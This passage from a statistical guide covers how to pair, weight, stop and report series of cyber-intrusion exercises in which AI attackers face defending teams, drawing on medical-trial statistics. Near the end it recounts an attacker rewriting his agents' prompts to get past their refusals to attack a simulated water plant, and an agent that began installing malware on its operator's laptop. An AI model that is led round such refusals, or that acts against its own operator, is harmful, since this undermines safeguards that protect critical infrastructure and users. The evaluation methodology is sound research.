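about that difference. At 50% this is 0.25, and at 95% it is 0.0475, about a fifth as much. After *n* matches, the standard error of the log-odds is roughly 1/√(*n* × *p*(1 − *p*)). Reducing it to 0.5 therefore takes 16 matches against an evenly matched team and about 84 against one that the attacker beats 95% of the time. Almost any attacker would beat the weak team, so another win there hardly helps to place it on the scale.

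Even pairings are best for ranking attackers or teams on a shared scale, but not for measuring one team's success rate in percentage points. The variance of that estimate is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, so an evenly matched team needs about five times as many matches as the weak one to reach the same precision.

The formula also ignores what the organisers already know. Expected information gain takes this into account by measuring how much a match should reduce their uncertainty, on average over its possible results. Uncertainty about a result with probability *p* is its entropy, measured in bits:

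H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain result has none. The expected gain from a match is

H(average *p*) − average of H(*p*),

where both averages run over the success rates that the organisers still consider possible. The first term is the total uncertainty about the result. The second is the part that would remain if they already knew the true rate, which is plain luck.

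### One choice among three teams

Suppose the organisers have three defending teams and consider two success rates equally likely for each.

| Team | Possible success rates | Average | Entropy of the result | Part due to luck | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% or 55% | 50% | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.007 bits |
| B | 20% or 80% | 50% | 1.000 | 0.722 | 0.278 bits |
| C | 85% or 95% | 90% | 0.469 | 0.448 | 0.021 bits |

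Ranking the teams by *p*(1 − *p*) at the average rate puts A and B joint first and C last. Ranking them by expected gain puts B far ahead and A last, because the organisers already know that A is an even match and another result against it would mostly be luck.

They play Team B, and the attacker wins. The probability that its success rate against B is 80% rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and the expected gain from another match against B falls to 0.18 bits. If the attacker also wins the next two matches against B, the expected gain falls to 0.018 bits, and Team C becomes the best choice.

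If the teams charge different fees, the organisers can divide each gain by the cost of the match. They should also check that someone will base a decision on the team's result. If nobody will do so for Team B, even a large gain about that team is of little use.

If the organisers always pick the team closest to an even match, a strong attacker and a weak one can both finish with a raw success rate near 50%. The organisers then need the strength scale to tell the attackers apart, and any conclusion depends on the scale's assumptions, such as the assumption that a team hard for one attacker is hard for all of them. The teams they pick most often may also differ from the ones they want to draw conclusions about. For example, an attacker may do well against university teams of its own level without being tested against a bank's security staff.

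### What happened in exam marking

Schools and exam boards have tried information-based pairing on a large scale. In adaptive comparative judgement, a judge sees two pieces of student work and says which is better, and software uses the results to choose later pairs. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021) describes a trial in which 28 judges ranked about 350 design portfolios with 3,416 comparisons, less than 6% of the possible pairs.

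The first four rounds paired portfolios with the same number of wins, as in a Swiss chess tournament. After that, the software aimed for pairs in which one portfolio had 2 to 1 odds of winning. Such a comparison gives 2/3 × 1/3 = 0.222 units of information, about 90% of the maximum, and judges found it easier than choosing between nearly equal portfolios.

Reliability estimates how much of the spread in the final scores reflects real differences in quality, with 1 as a perfect result. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order*, reported a reliability of 0.97 for 564 geography essays. But Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can produce values above 0.8 from random data.

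For example, if judges compare 16 essays over four Swiss rounds, one essay always finishes with four wins, four with three, six with two, four with one and one with none. This happens whether the judges read carefully or toss coins, so the spread of scores is not evidence that they agree about quality. In later rounds, an essay that reached the top by luck is mostly compared with other highly ranked essays and seldom with a low-ranked one, although losing to a low-ranked essay would do the most to correct its rating.

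Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, then tested the method on real English essays. The reported reliability was 0.97 in the adaptive study, 0.82 when judges compared every essay in a subset with every other, and 0.70 in a separate study without adaptive pairing. Yet the scores from that separate study agreed slightly better with the principal examiner's marks than the adaptive study's scores did. Adaptive pairing had made the results look much more reliable without making them noticeably more accurate.

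*Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024) reports that one software company responded by making its pairing less adaptive, and that the largest platform, No More Marking, stopped investigating adaptive pairing of its own. Kimbell presents the less adaptive pairing as a solution. RM Compare's *Tackling Reliability in Adaptive Comparative Judgement* also tells customers they can be reassured, but the company sells the method.

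In *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, Kinnear, Jones and Davies list split-halves reliability as one alternative. It compares the rankings from two separate groups of judges. For intrusion exercises, this would mean running the whole steered series twice, which would be more convincing than a vendor's assurance, but few organisers could afford it. With 21 matches, organisers would do better to show how often each pairing occurred and who won, and not publish a reliability figure.

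### A minimum chance for every pairing

The simplest precaution is to choose teams at random, with unequal probabilities that never fall below a set minimum. In the example, the organisers could play Team B 60% of the time and Teams A and C 20% each. Every team then keeps supplying results throughout the series, so a change in conditions can show up in all of their results. Robertson and colleagues note that limits on the allocation probabilities also make standard large-sample tests valid for designs that would otherwise commit to a single treatment, but twenty-one matches are too few to rely on those tests.

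Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous AI models and vote for the better one. Under its policy, updated in April 2026, a public model's chance of selection is "typically uniform, with adjustments". Every comparison must include at least one public model, and at least 20% of comparisons must be between two. In a reply to critics, Arena said it shows the best models more often to improve the experience for users. This steers comparisons for the participants' benefit, as in a drug trial. The steering does less damage than in the Michigan trial because every model still gets many votes. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, even an unreleased model gets at least 1,000 votes before its developer sees a rating, unless the developer withdraws it.

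### Weighting the results

If the organisers record the selection probabilities before each match, they can correct the overall success rate afterwards. They multiply each result by

(the team's share in the target average) / (its probability of selection).

Suppose the target is a plain average of the three teams, and the true success rates are 50% against A, 20% against B and 90% against C, which makes the target 53%. If the organisers played B 80% of the time and the others 10% each, the raw success rate would average 30%. With weights, a win against B counts as 0.333/0.8 = 0.42 and a win against A or C as 0.333/0.1 = 3.33, which brings the average back to 53%.

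The large weights make the estimate noisy, because one lucky win against Team A can change it a lot. The last column shows how many matches with equal selection probabilities would be as informative as 21 weighted ones.

| Chance of playing A, B and C | Average raw success rate | Equivalent number of matches |
|---|---|---|
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 53% | 21 |
| 20%, 60%, 20% | 40% | 10 |
| 10%, 80%, 10% | 30% | 4 |

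The weights exist only if the minimum probability is above zero. That probability would be zero if the organisers always played the team with the highest expected gain.

The organisers could instead calculate a success rate for each team and average the three. In the last row, this average would be as informative as about 13 matches if the teams played as often as expected. But A and C would each have an 11% chance of never playing, and steering also biases the rates. Suppose the attacker has a 50% chance against some team, and the organisers play that team a second time only if the attacker wins the first match. The observed rate is 0% half the time, 50% a quarter of the time and 100% a quarter of the time. The average is 37.5%, below the true 50%, because the organisers never play the second match that could raise the rate after a loss.

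Robertson and colleagues give the general formula for a design without early stopping:

bias = −Cov(*N*, observed rate) / E(*N*),

where *N* is the number of matches against that team. In this example, the covariance is 0.1875 and the average number of matches is 1.5, which gives a bias of −12.5 percentage points. The bias shrinks if every team plays more matches, which is another argument for a high minimum.

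### Setting aside a random block

For the main published claim, the safest course is to reserve some matches for randomly drawn teams. The organisers could draw the team for each of 14 matches with equal chances, and choose the teams for the other seven according to what they expect to learn. Since each draw is independent, the attacker's chance of success in every random match is its average over the three teams, as long as the teams themselves do not change. The binomial arithmetic for a fixed design then applies, and six successes in 14 would support the claim that this average is above 20%, with a false positive rate of 4.4%.

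The drawback is that power falls from 90.5% with 21 random matches to 78.8% with 14. Organisers who can't accept that could keep all 21 matches random and pay for a few extra steered ones.

The organizers should mix random and steered matches, so that all of one kind don't come before a change in the network and all of the other kind after it. They also have to label each match as random or steered before it starts, because otherwise someone could later move an inconvenient result out of the random group. If the claim is meant to cover companies in general, the draw has to include teams that resemble those companies' defenders, because random selection among three university teams can only give an average for those three.

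## Trials stopped early for benefit: why their effects look too large

A stopping rule that controls the false positive rate as designed can still produce a misleading estimate of the attacker's success rate. A series stopped early for success stops when the attacker's score is high, and a high score is often partly luck. Medical statisticians have known this for decades but disagree about how much it matters.

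### The 2010 review

*Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010) compared 91 trials that stopped early for apparent benefit with 424 matched trials that did not. The trials covered 63 medical questions, and the reviewers who matched them did not see the results.

For each trial, the researchers calculated the relative risk, which is the risk of an outcome such as death with the treatment divided by the risk without it. They divided the relative risk in the stopped trials by the relative risk in the matching completed trials. This ratio averaged 0.71, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 0.77. If a treatment cut the risk by 20% in completed trials, the relative risk in stopped trials would average 0.8 × 0.71 = 0.57, a cut of 43%. For 39 of the 63 questions, the completed trials together showed no significant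 benefit.

The gap was largest when the stopped trial had recorded few events, such as deaths or strokes:

| Events in the stopped trial | Average ratio of relative risks |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 200 | 0.37 |
| 200 to 500 | 0.65 |
| More than 500 | 0.88 |

Having a formal stopping rule made no significant difference once the analysis adjusted for the number of events. In an intrusion exercise, the events are the attacker's successes, so a series of 21 matches has at most 21 events. The ratios from medical trials do not apply to such a series, but chance can distort its result even more.

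### The same effect in 21 matches

The alpha-spending design for the running example stops at five wins in seven matches or seven in 14, and otherwise requires eight in 21. Suppose the attacker's true rate is 50%. All 128 possible sequences of seven results are then equally likely. Of these, 21 contain five wins, seven contain six and one contains seven, so 29 of 128 series (22.7%) stop at the first look. Their average success rate is

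(21 × 5 + 7 × 6 + 1 × 7) / (29 × 7) = 154/203 = 75.9%.

In 6,371 of the 16,384 possible sequences of 14 results, the attacker wins at most four of the first seven matches and at least seven of all 14, so the series stops at the second look. These sequences average 7.80 wins, or 55.7%. Another 6,301 sequences continue to the last look, with an average of 5.12 wins in the first 14 matches. The last seven matches add 3.5 wins on average, for a total of 8.62 wins in 21, or 41.1%.

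| Series ends after | Share of series | Average observed rate |
|---|---|---|
| 7 matches | 22.7% | 75.9% |
| 14 matches | 38.9% | 55.7% |
| 21 matches | 38.5% | 41.1% |

The average over all series is

0.2266 × 0.7586 + 0.3889 × 0.5571 + 0.3846 × 0.4107 ≈ 0.55.

The design overstates the success rate of an attacker whose true rate is 50% by about five percentage points on average, and by 26 points when the series stops at the first look. This happens because the series ends after a lucky first block, before later matches can correct the estimate, but continues after an unlucky one.

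The next table shows what happens at the first look for other attackers.

| True success rate | Chance of stopping after 7 matches | Average observed rate if it stops there |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5% | 73% |
| 35% | 5.6% | 74% |
| 50% | 22.7% | 76% |
| 80% | 85.2% | 85% |

A series can stop early for benefit after seven runs only if the attacker has won at least five (71%), so the observed rate after such a stop is nearly the same whether the true rate is 20% or 50%. The exaggeration is small for a very strong attacker.

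### What the critics said

In July 2010, JAMA, which had published the review, printed four letters criticizing it under the title *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit*. Scott Berry, whose company designs adaptive trials, and two colleagues compared the review to a drug trial in which researchers wait for the outcomes and then assign the patients who did well to the treatment group. Whether a trial stops early depends on its results, so the stopped trials were bound to show larger effects. Steven Goodman, Donald Berry and Janet Wittes wrote that bias is a property of a whole procedure, averaged over every result it could produce, and that the term does not apply to the stopped trials alone.

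In the running example, if every attacker has a true rate of 50%, series that stop at either early look average an observed rate of 63%, and those that reach the last look average 41%. Because of this sorting, a reviewer who compared the two groups would find a 22-point gap between identical attackers.

But sorting the completed trials probably explains only part of the review's result, because Bassler and colleagues recorded a planned stopping rule in only 13% of them. If 13% of the comparison series in the running example had the rule and the rest always played 21 matches, the comparison group would average 49%, still 14 points below the stopped series. Some of the other completed trials may have had unreported stopping rules.

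Korn, Freidlin and Mooney of the US National Cancer Institute objected to how the stopped trials were matched with completed ones. The stopped trials of trastuzumab, a breast cancer drug, treated patients after surgery, but two of the three completed trials treated patients whose cancer had spread. The third completed trial found about the same benefit as the stopped trials. Their criticism of that comparison is fair, but poor matching does not seem to explain the average gap between stopped and completed trials, because the gap was no smaller for the most closely matched questions.

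In *Stopping or Reporting Early for Positive Results in Randomized Clinical Trials* (2009), the same three researchers had earlier followed up cancer trials that released positive results early. According to *Equipoise lost in pancreatic cancer*, 17 of 18 trials had a similar or only modestly smaller effect at the final analysis. Some of this agreement is automatic, because the final analysis includes the early data.

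*Stopping clinical trials early for benefit* (Freidlin and Korn, 2009) compares stopped trials with fixed-size trials that also had a positive result, because those results are also partly due to luck. In the running example, positive series average 52% under the fixed design and 57% with early stopping, so early stopping accounts for about five of the seven points of exaggeration.

In their reply to the letters, Bassler and colleagues reported that the ratio was 0.85 when the comparison included the stopped trials. They also listed other possible influences on the published record, including publication bias, loose use of stopping rules, and a "freezing effect" in which an apparent success discourages further trials. Neither ratio therefore cleanly measures what a well-run stopping rule does. Readers should still expect the effect in a small stopped trial to shrink in later research, as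 the review shows. This shrinkage is not evidence of a faulty design, however, because the critics show that a design with little overall bias also produces it.

Ellenberg, DeMets and Fleming accepted that trials stopped early tend to overestimate benefit, but thought that existing methods could correct this and that the bias was a poor reason to keep giving patients a worse treatment. Organisers of an intrusion exercise have no patients to protect, so they mainly choose between running fewer matches and getting a better estimate.

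### Why leaving out stopped series makes things worse

Some reviewers respond by leaving out trials that stopped early. Law, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing precision-weighted bias as a performance measure*, report that GRADE, a framework for rating medical evidence, recommends repeating an analysis without these trials and trusting that version more if the results differ. But the remaining trials are those without a lucky start. Schou and Marschner (2011), in *Biases in clinical trials with sequential monitoring*, found that leaving out the stopped trials makes treatments look too weak, and that the most biased of the remaining trials are also the most overweighted. In the running example, the remaining series average 41% instead of 50%.

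Organisers who combine several series should therefore keep all of them and divide the total wins by the total number of matches. If the attacker's true success rate is 50%, a series averages 7.55 wins in 15.1 matches, which is exactly 50%. Averaging the success rates of the series gives 55% because a lucky series of seven matches counts as much as one of 21.

Law and colleagues explain this with trials of a useless treatment that stop halfway if the treatment looks better than the control. Half the trials stop, and these overestimate the effect by some amount *B*. The others underestimate it by *B*/2, because the second half of their data dilutes the bad start. The simple average is *B*/4 too high. But a completed trial has twice as much data as a stopped one, so the average error weighted by amount of data is (*B* − 2 × *B*/2)/3 = 0.

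Meta-analyses usually weight each trial by the inverse of its estimated variance. For a pass/fail series with seven wins in seven matches, the usual variance estimate is zero, which would give that series infinite weight. Weighting by the number of matches avoids this.

### Correcting a single series

Organisers with only one series can correct its estimate, although medical researchers rarely do. *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II* (Robertson, Choodari-Oskooei and colleagues, 2022) cites a review of 46 group-sequential trials that stopped early, three of which disclosed a correction.

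Suppose a series stops at the second look with seven wins in 14, a raw rate of 50%. A median-unbiased estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. To calculate it, organisers have to decide which results count as stronger than the one they got. Stage-wise ordering ranks an earlier stop for success above a later one, and more wins above fewer at the same look. Stronger results are then any stop at the first look and any stop at the second with at least eight wins. The estimate is the true rate at which the chance of a stronger result, plus half the chance of the actual result, is 50%. Trying different rates gives 49.1%, where the parts are:

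- a stop at the first look: 21.2%
- a stop at the second look with eight or more wins: 19.8%
- half the chance of a stop with exactly seven: 9.0%

So this correction is less than one percentage point. The same ordering gives an exact 95% confidence interval from 22% to 76%, compared with 23% to 77% if the organisers ignore the rule. With 14 matches, ordinary sampling error is far larger than either change.

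An estimate whose average equals the true rate moves further. Every series plays the first seven matches, so the success rate in those matches is unbiased. Organisers can improve on it by averaging over all the orders in which the wins could have occurred. Seven wins in 14 matches can occur in 2,941 orders without the series stopping at the first look. The first seven matches include four wins in 1,225 of these orders, three wins in another 1,225, two wins in 441, one win in 49 and no wins in one. The average is 9,506/2,941 = 3.23 wins in seven, or 46.2%. Porcher and Desseaux (2012), in *What inference for two-stage phase II trials?*, recommend this type of estimate for small cancer trials.

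Neither method helps much when a series stops at the first look, where the exaggeration is greatest. If a series stops there with five wins in seven, both estimates stay at about 71%, and the stage-wise interval is the same as the ordinary one, 29% to 96%. The unbiased estimate is right on average only because it lowers the estimates for series that stop later.

Statisticians can instead calculate an estimate that allows for the series having stopped at the first look. In a series this short, the result can be absurd. Here the maximum-likelihood estimate is 0%, despite the five wins, because five is the lowest score that could have stopped the series, and a series that stops at the first look is most likely to have exactly that score when the true rate is close to zero. In larger trials, such methods can give very wide intervals. In simulations based on a multiple sclerosis trial, *Confidence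 intervals for adaptive trial designs II* (2024) found that, after a first-look stop, one method produced intervals about three times as wide as the ordinary one, and another more than four times as wide.

Robertson and colleagues use the same trial, which tested a cannabis extract for muscle stiffness and narrowly missed the threshold for stopping early. The uncorrected difference in the share of patients with relief was 13.7 percentage points. Corrections that average over all possible outcomes of the trial lowered it to between 12.8 and 13.4, while corrections that take into account that the trial continued raised it to 17.2 or 19.1. Organisers should therefore choose a correction before the first match, so that they can't pick whichever one gives the result they prefer.

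Goodman and his co-authors prefer shrinkage, which moves an extreme estimate towards more plausible values. A prior does this automatically, but the estimate then depends on which prior is used. After five wins in seven, the posterior mean is 67% with a uniform prior and 41% with the sceptical beta(2, 8). When an attacker's true success rate is 50% and the exercise stops at the first look, the sceptical prior gives an average estimate of 43%, so it overcorrects. Estimates from trials with Bayesian stopping rules also need caution, since *Covariate Adjustment in Bayesian Adaptive Randomized Controlled Trials* (2022) found overestimates in simulated trials that used one.

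### Playing on after the decision

The most dependable remedy is to play all 21 matches, even if organisers declare the attacker's win rate above 20% after five wins in the first seven. If they do this in every series, the observed rate for an attacker whose true win rate is 50% averages exactly 50%. In series that passed at the first look, the rate over all 21 matches still averages 59%, because it includes the lucky start. The 14 later matches alone average 50%, with a standard error of 13 points.

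*Clinical trials with interim analyses* (2024) gives a model report of a trial whose monitoring committee recommends stopping for efficacy after 255 events. The trial continues to an updated analysis after 500 events or six years of follow-up.

Continuing after the stopping rule is met uses matches that stopping early would have saved, so it makes sense only if someone needs an estimate of the attacker's success rate. A company that uses the rate from a stopped series as its baseline for testing a new defence could wrongly credit the defence with a drop in that rate. An attacker with a true success rate of 50% that scored 76% in the stopped series will score about 50% in a repeat, even if the defence has no effect.

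### Comparing models and publishing rates

Suppose organisers test two models separately with the same rule, and both have a true rate of 50%. In 17% of such comparisons, one series stops at the first look while the other reaches the last, and the observed rates then differ by 35 percentage points on average. Comparing only the first seven matches of each series removes this bias, but the difference then has a standard error of 27 percentage points. If the comparison is the main purpose, both models should play the same number of matches.

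Stopping for futility, by contrast, makes published rates too low. If an attacker's true success rate is 50%, exercises stopped after it wins three or fewer of 14 attempts will show an average rate of 20%. *A systematic survey of randomised trials that stopped early* likewise warns that trials stopped for futility can substantially underestimate a treatment's effect.

### What a report should disclose

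A success rate from a stopped series should be published with its stopping rule, including the maximum number of matches, the planned looks, the thresholds and the chosen correction. Medical reports often omit such details. Of the 91 stopped trials in the 2010 review, 22 had no planned stopping rule and 47 did not report how many looks they had planned.

The report should also give the score at every interim look, including unplanned looks and those after which the exercise continued. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting medical trials, recommends reporting who decided to stop and what part the funder played. A report on an intrusion exercise should likewise state whether the model's developer saw the scores or took part in the decision to stop.

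If matches are still under way when the series stops, organisers should let them finish and report the score with and without them. Suppose the series stops at five wins in seven while two more matches are running, and the attacker loses both. The conclusion under the stopping rule still rests on the first seven matches, but the observed win rate falls from 71% to 56%. Leaving out unfinished matches could also favour the attacker if its wins tend to be quick and its failures last until the time limit.

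Organisers should list every series they began, including those they abandoned, because readers who see only the successful series cannot allow for the added risk of a false positive. If organisers run three series against attackers whose true rate is exactly 20%, the chance that at least one gives a false positive is 13%, compared with 4.7% for a single series.

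## A live competition with human defending teams: what breaks the stopping rules

Most of the error rates calculated so far assume that matches are independent and equally hard, which may not be true against human defending teams. A student competition in April 2026 brought AI systems and human teams together on live networks, and few of the earlier designs would fit such an event without changes.

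### The 2026 national student competition

The University of Texas at San Antonio runs the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition every year. In 2026, ten student teams that had won regional contests spent two days defending networks against experienced security professionals. The New York Times reports that Anthropic entered an eleventh team of up to 32 Claude agents, which worked with little human help and finished seventh.

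The attackers also used AI, but they directed it themselves. Qweary (2026), who was one of them, reports in *Swarnam at NCCDC Nationals* that about 30 people attacked, with two to four assigned to each defending team. Some attackers left their agents working while they went to lunch. Others had to step in, for example when an agent started installing malware on its operator's laptop.

The competition differs greatly from a test of an autonomous attacker, because a break-in reflects the combined skill of the people and their tools, and the only AI that worked mostly alone was defending. The attackers also differed from one defending team to the next, so a team's rank depends partly on who attacked it. The organisers did not score each attack as a success or a failure, but ranked teams by points that rewarded keeping services running and penalised stolen data. Seventh place is therefore a single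 result for one group of agents against one group of attackers.

Claude's earlier ranks are no easier to interpret. Anthropic (2025) reports that Claude came 10th of 28 in an eight-hour qualifying round in February 2025 and sixth of nine in a two-day regional round the next month. In the qualifier, the attackers targeted Claude less aggressively than the human teams, and Anthropic's researchers had accidentally given it an outdated tool. By the regional round they had improved its tools, and Claude, unlike the students, did not have to defend physical devices such as security cameras. Because so much changed between events, the ranks are weak evidence of whether the model itself improved.

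### Standoff, and the search for an autonomous attacker

In October 2026 the Russian security company Positive Technologies held an eight-hour exercise called Standoff. *ИИ вышел на киберполигон. На Standoff у хакеров появились цифровые напарники* (Antipov, 2026) describes how teams from banks, government, retail and other sectors investigated attacks by people and by AI agents. The teams had to reconstruct each attack from entry point to target and work out whether a person or an agent was behind it. The organisers scored the accuracy of the investigation and the likely damage to a simulated business. They gave more weight to complete evidence after a data leak and to speed after an attack on equipment.

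Standoff therefore measured how well people investigate AI attacks, and its published results do not include how often the AI agents reached their targets. An automated investigation system also took part, but the organisers released no score comparable with the human teams' scores. In a separate trial in September, 33 of 310 AI agents completed a full training attack.

Autonomous attackers have rarely faced human defenders in public. The clearest case is a three-day engagement at an unnamed institution, which Armadin (2026) announced in a press release. Armadin's attacker worked without human operators, while staff and software from another company, TENEX.ai, responded. Armadin reports 17 million offensive actions and 38 validated attack paths, but no success criterion for scoring the engagement as a match. Even if it could be scored, it would be a single match. Both companies sell the products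 involved.

Kovacs (2026) reports in *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training* that NATO's cyber defence centre has also added AI agents to offensive training. None of these organisers appears to have published a stopping rule.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) reports more systematic tests with AI defenders, in which an autonomous attacker faced networks with and without defending agents. On two simulated networks, with six and 30 machines, the attacker reached every target when there was no defender and none against the best defence. On a business network, one defending model reduced the number of compromised machines by 45%. A smaller model detected the attacker ten times faster but still lost 11 of 13 machines, the same as with no defender.

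Human teams may differ less than these models, but the results suggest that the choice of defender can decide a match, which is a serious problem for a series with only a few teams.

### When matches run at the same time

All the teams at the student competition defended at once, so an interim look could not have saved any staff time. Organisers of such an event should use a fixed threshold and analyse the results at the end.

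Ten teams give the organisers a fairly weak test. Suppose each of the ten student teams had faced the same autonomous attacker once. The organisers would need five successes to declare its success rate above 20%, with a false positive rate of 3.3%. If the attacker's true success rate were 50%, the test would have only a 62% chance of detecting that it was above 20%.

If an exercise lasts several days, organisers can look at the results between days, but this works only if new teams play each day. If the same teams return to the same network, the second day continues the same matches. This happened at the student competition, where attackers returned to machines they had already broken into.

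Organisers also have to wait until every match in a block has a result, because quick wins arrive before failures that run to the time limit. Suppose 14 matches start together, and the organisers stop as soon as five of the first seven results are wins. If every win arrives before any loss, they will declare success whenever the attacker wins at least five of the 14 matches. An attacker with a 20% chance of winning each match does that 13.0% of the time, but would win at least five of seven matches chosen beforehand only 0.47% of the time.

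Matches that run at the same time can also share a cause of failure. The attackers at the student competition had hidden the same malware in every team's network. When they activated it, nearly every team's services went down together, and Qweary recalls that only the team that had found the malware first stayed up. Results like these contain much less information than ten separate break-ins would.

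### Why three teams are not enough

Organisers might plan to hire three defending teams and have each play a block of seven matches. Under the group-sequential design for the running example, they would conclude that the attacker's win rate is above 20% if the attacker has five wins after seven matches, seven after 14 or eight after 21. The design's false positive rate is 4.7% when matches are independent.

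Suppose instead that the attacker always beats 20% of the teams the organisers could hire and never beats the rest. The attacker's average success rate is still 20%, so any positive result is a false positive.

The first team falls with probability 20%. The attacker then wins all seven matches and passes the threshold of five. If the first team holds, the second falls with probability 20%, which gives the attacker seven wins in 14, exactly enough to pass. If only the third team falls, the attacker finishes with seven wins in 21, one too few. The false positive rate is therefore

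0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36, or 36%.

The early thresholds depend on a weak attacker seldom winning five of seven matches by luck. Here it needs to be lucky only once, when the organisers draw a vulnerable team. Under the fixed design, which requires eight wins in 21 matches, it would need to face two vulnerable teams, but the false positive rate still rises from 4.3% to 10.4%.

Real teams are unlikely to be this extreme. The last column of the next table assumes that the attacker's success rate is 10% against three quarters of teams and 50% against the rest, so the average is still 20%. All the percentages in the table are false positive rates for the group-sequential design.

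| Who plays the 21 matches | Teams that always or never fall | Success rates of 10% or 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 21 teams, one match each | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 7 teams, one match each in every block | 14.8% | 7.4% |
| 3 teams, one block each | 36.0% | 15.4% |

If every match uses a new, randomly drawn team, differences between teams don't invalidate the stopping rules, because each match has an overall 20% chance of success and the result of one match gives no information about the next team.

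Statisticians measure the loss of information with the intraclass correlation ρ, the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between teams. If each team plays *m* of the *n* matches, the series is about as informative as

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent matches. In the last column, the variance between teams is 0.03 and the total variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so ρ is about 0.19. Twenty-one matches against three teams are then worth about ten independent ones, and 21 against seven teams are worth about 15.

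The betting test from the robot comparisons does not solve this problem. It allows conditions to change only while the attacker's chance of winning the next match stays at or below 20%, but once a vulnerable team has fallen, its chance of falling again is 100%. In the three-team example, the betting test also has a false positive rate of 36%.

### Counting teams instead of matches

One remedy is to make the team the unit of analysis, for example by counting only each team's first match. Three teams are then too few to establish much. If the organisers require the attacker to beat all three, the power to detect an attacker that beats half of all teams is only 12.5%. If they require it to beat at least two, the false positive rate is 10.4%. With seven teams, requiring at least four wins gives a false positive rate of 3.3% and a power of 50%.

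Organisers with seven teams can also keep all 21 matches and raise the final threshold from eight wins to ten. This lowers the false positive rate to 3.3% if each team either always falls or never does, and to about 2.5% in the milder case. Power is 73% if an attacker has a 50% chance of beating each team, but it drops to 50% if half the teams always fall and the rest never do.

Fresh teams are better if the organisers can find them. Twenty-one teams playing one match each need the same 168 person-days as three teams playing seven, but the organisers must recruit and brief more people. This is realistic for a large organisation. *Elastic on Defence Cyber Marvel 2026* (Garside, 2026) describes a five-day British military exercise with up to 40 teams, more than 2,500 participants and over 5,000 virtual systems. Most organisers would have to run something smaller or join an event of this kind.

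Before the exercise, organisers should calibrate the design by simulation, as they would for a Bayesian rule, but draw a separate success rate for each team from an assumed distribution. They probably won't know how much real teams differ, so they should try several distributions with an average of 20% and choose thresholds that keep the false positive rate acceptable under every plausible one.

The same simulation should include anything a whole block shares. If a monitoring fault makes the attacker's success rate 50% on a quarter of event days and the rate is 10% on the others, the false positive rate is 15.4% even with 21 different teams, because the problem is the same as in the three-team case, with days in place of teams.

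### Teams learn and attackers change

If defenders learn during a series, it is less likely to detect a strong attacker. Suppose the teams share what they have seen, and the attacker's success rate falls from 50% on the first day to 35% on the second and 20% on the third. The power of the group-sequential design then falls from 90.8% to 53%. As in the fixed design, a better defence does not raise the false positive rate, but failing to reach the threshold is no longer strong evidence that the attacker is weak.

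Fresh teams avoid this loss of power only if they do not share notes before the series ends. After the student competition, Qweary's AI system produced a 703-line report that assessed the defending team and gave a fix for every technique the attackers had used. Such a report is useful for training, but in a series of matches the organisers should withhold it until the last team has played.

The attacker can change too. On the evening of the competition's first day, Qweary used that day's results to rewrite his agents' instructions, particularly to overcome their refusals to attack a simulated water plant. That night Anthropic flagged his account for violating its terms of service, then approved it by morning after he filled in a form about his intended use. Several other attackers ran into refusals. A measured success rate could therefore change overnight because of a new prompt or a decision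 about an account, even with the same underlying model.

Organisers should freeze the model version, instructions, tools and computing budget before the series begins. If the developer can update the model remotely, organisers need its written commitment to keep the tested version available. They also have to decide how to score refusals. A refusal counts as a failure if they want to know what the released product would do, but testing the model's underlying skill requires access with the relevant safeguards removed.

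If a change cannot wait, the organisers should end the series and begin another with the new version. Combining the results of the two series would give a success rate for a mixture of attackers that nobody plans to use.

### Ending one match early

Some matches look lost long before the time limit. Stopping such a match early saves staff time without ending the series, but it changes the data the series depends on, because the organisers have to record a result they did not observe.

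In *EarlyEval*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on unattended AI agents. They used more than 21,000 completed runs on three benchmarks to train one program to predict success and another to predict failure. After each step of a new run, the programs update their predictions based on signs such as repeated actions and error messages. If either program estimates a high enough probability for the outcome it predicts, the run stops and that prediction becomes its score.

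On a set of 500 software bugs, a 95% confidence threshold ended about 35% of runs early and saved 26% of the steps. The predictions were right in 95% of the stopped runs, and an agent's overall score changed by 1.1 percentage points on average. A 75% threshold saved 63% of the steps, but the average change in score rose to 4.1 percentage points.

Failure was easier to predict than success, except on the software bugs, where they were about equally easy. In Toolathlon, a set of tasks in which an agent must use other software, the method stopped 27.6% of runs as failures, and 3.4% of those would have succeeded. Multiplying these rates gives a loss of 0.9 percentage points, which matches the reported change in the average score. Stopping only apparent failures can never raise a score, so it makes an attacker look weaker than it is.

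A false success does more harm to a test against a threshold. Suppose an attacker has a true success rate of 20%, and the organisers wrongly record 5% of its failed matches as successes. The recorded rate then averages 24%, and the false positive rate of the group-sequential design rises from 4.7% to 11.4%. EarlyEval can make errors on this scale, since false successes made up 5.6% of all runs at its loosest setting, on command-line tasks with agent software it had not seen in training.

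Organisers of live exercises do not have records of thousands of matches against human teams to train such predictors on. An attacker that has been stuck for hours may also get through when a tired defender misses an alarm, and organisers cannot learn about this from the behaviour of unattended agents. It is safer to end a match only when the attacker has reached its objective, the time limit has passed, or the referee can confirm that the attacker has lost all access and cannot regain it under the rules.

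The time limit affects the result. GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs on Zero Energy took a median of 15.4 hours, so an eight-hour limit would have turned more than half of those successes into failures. Organisers should include the limit in the claim they test, for example "succeeds within eight hours".

### When a match has to stop for safety

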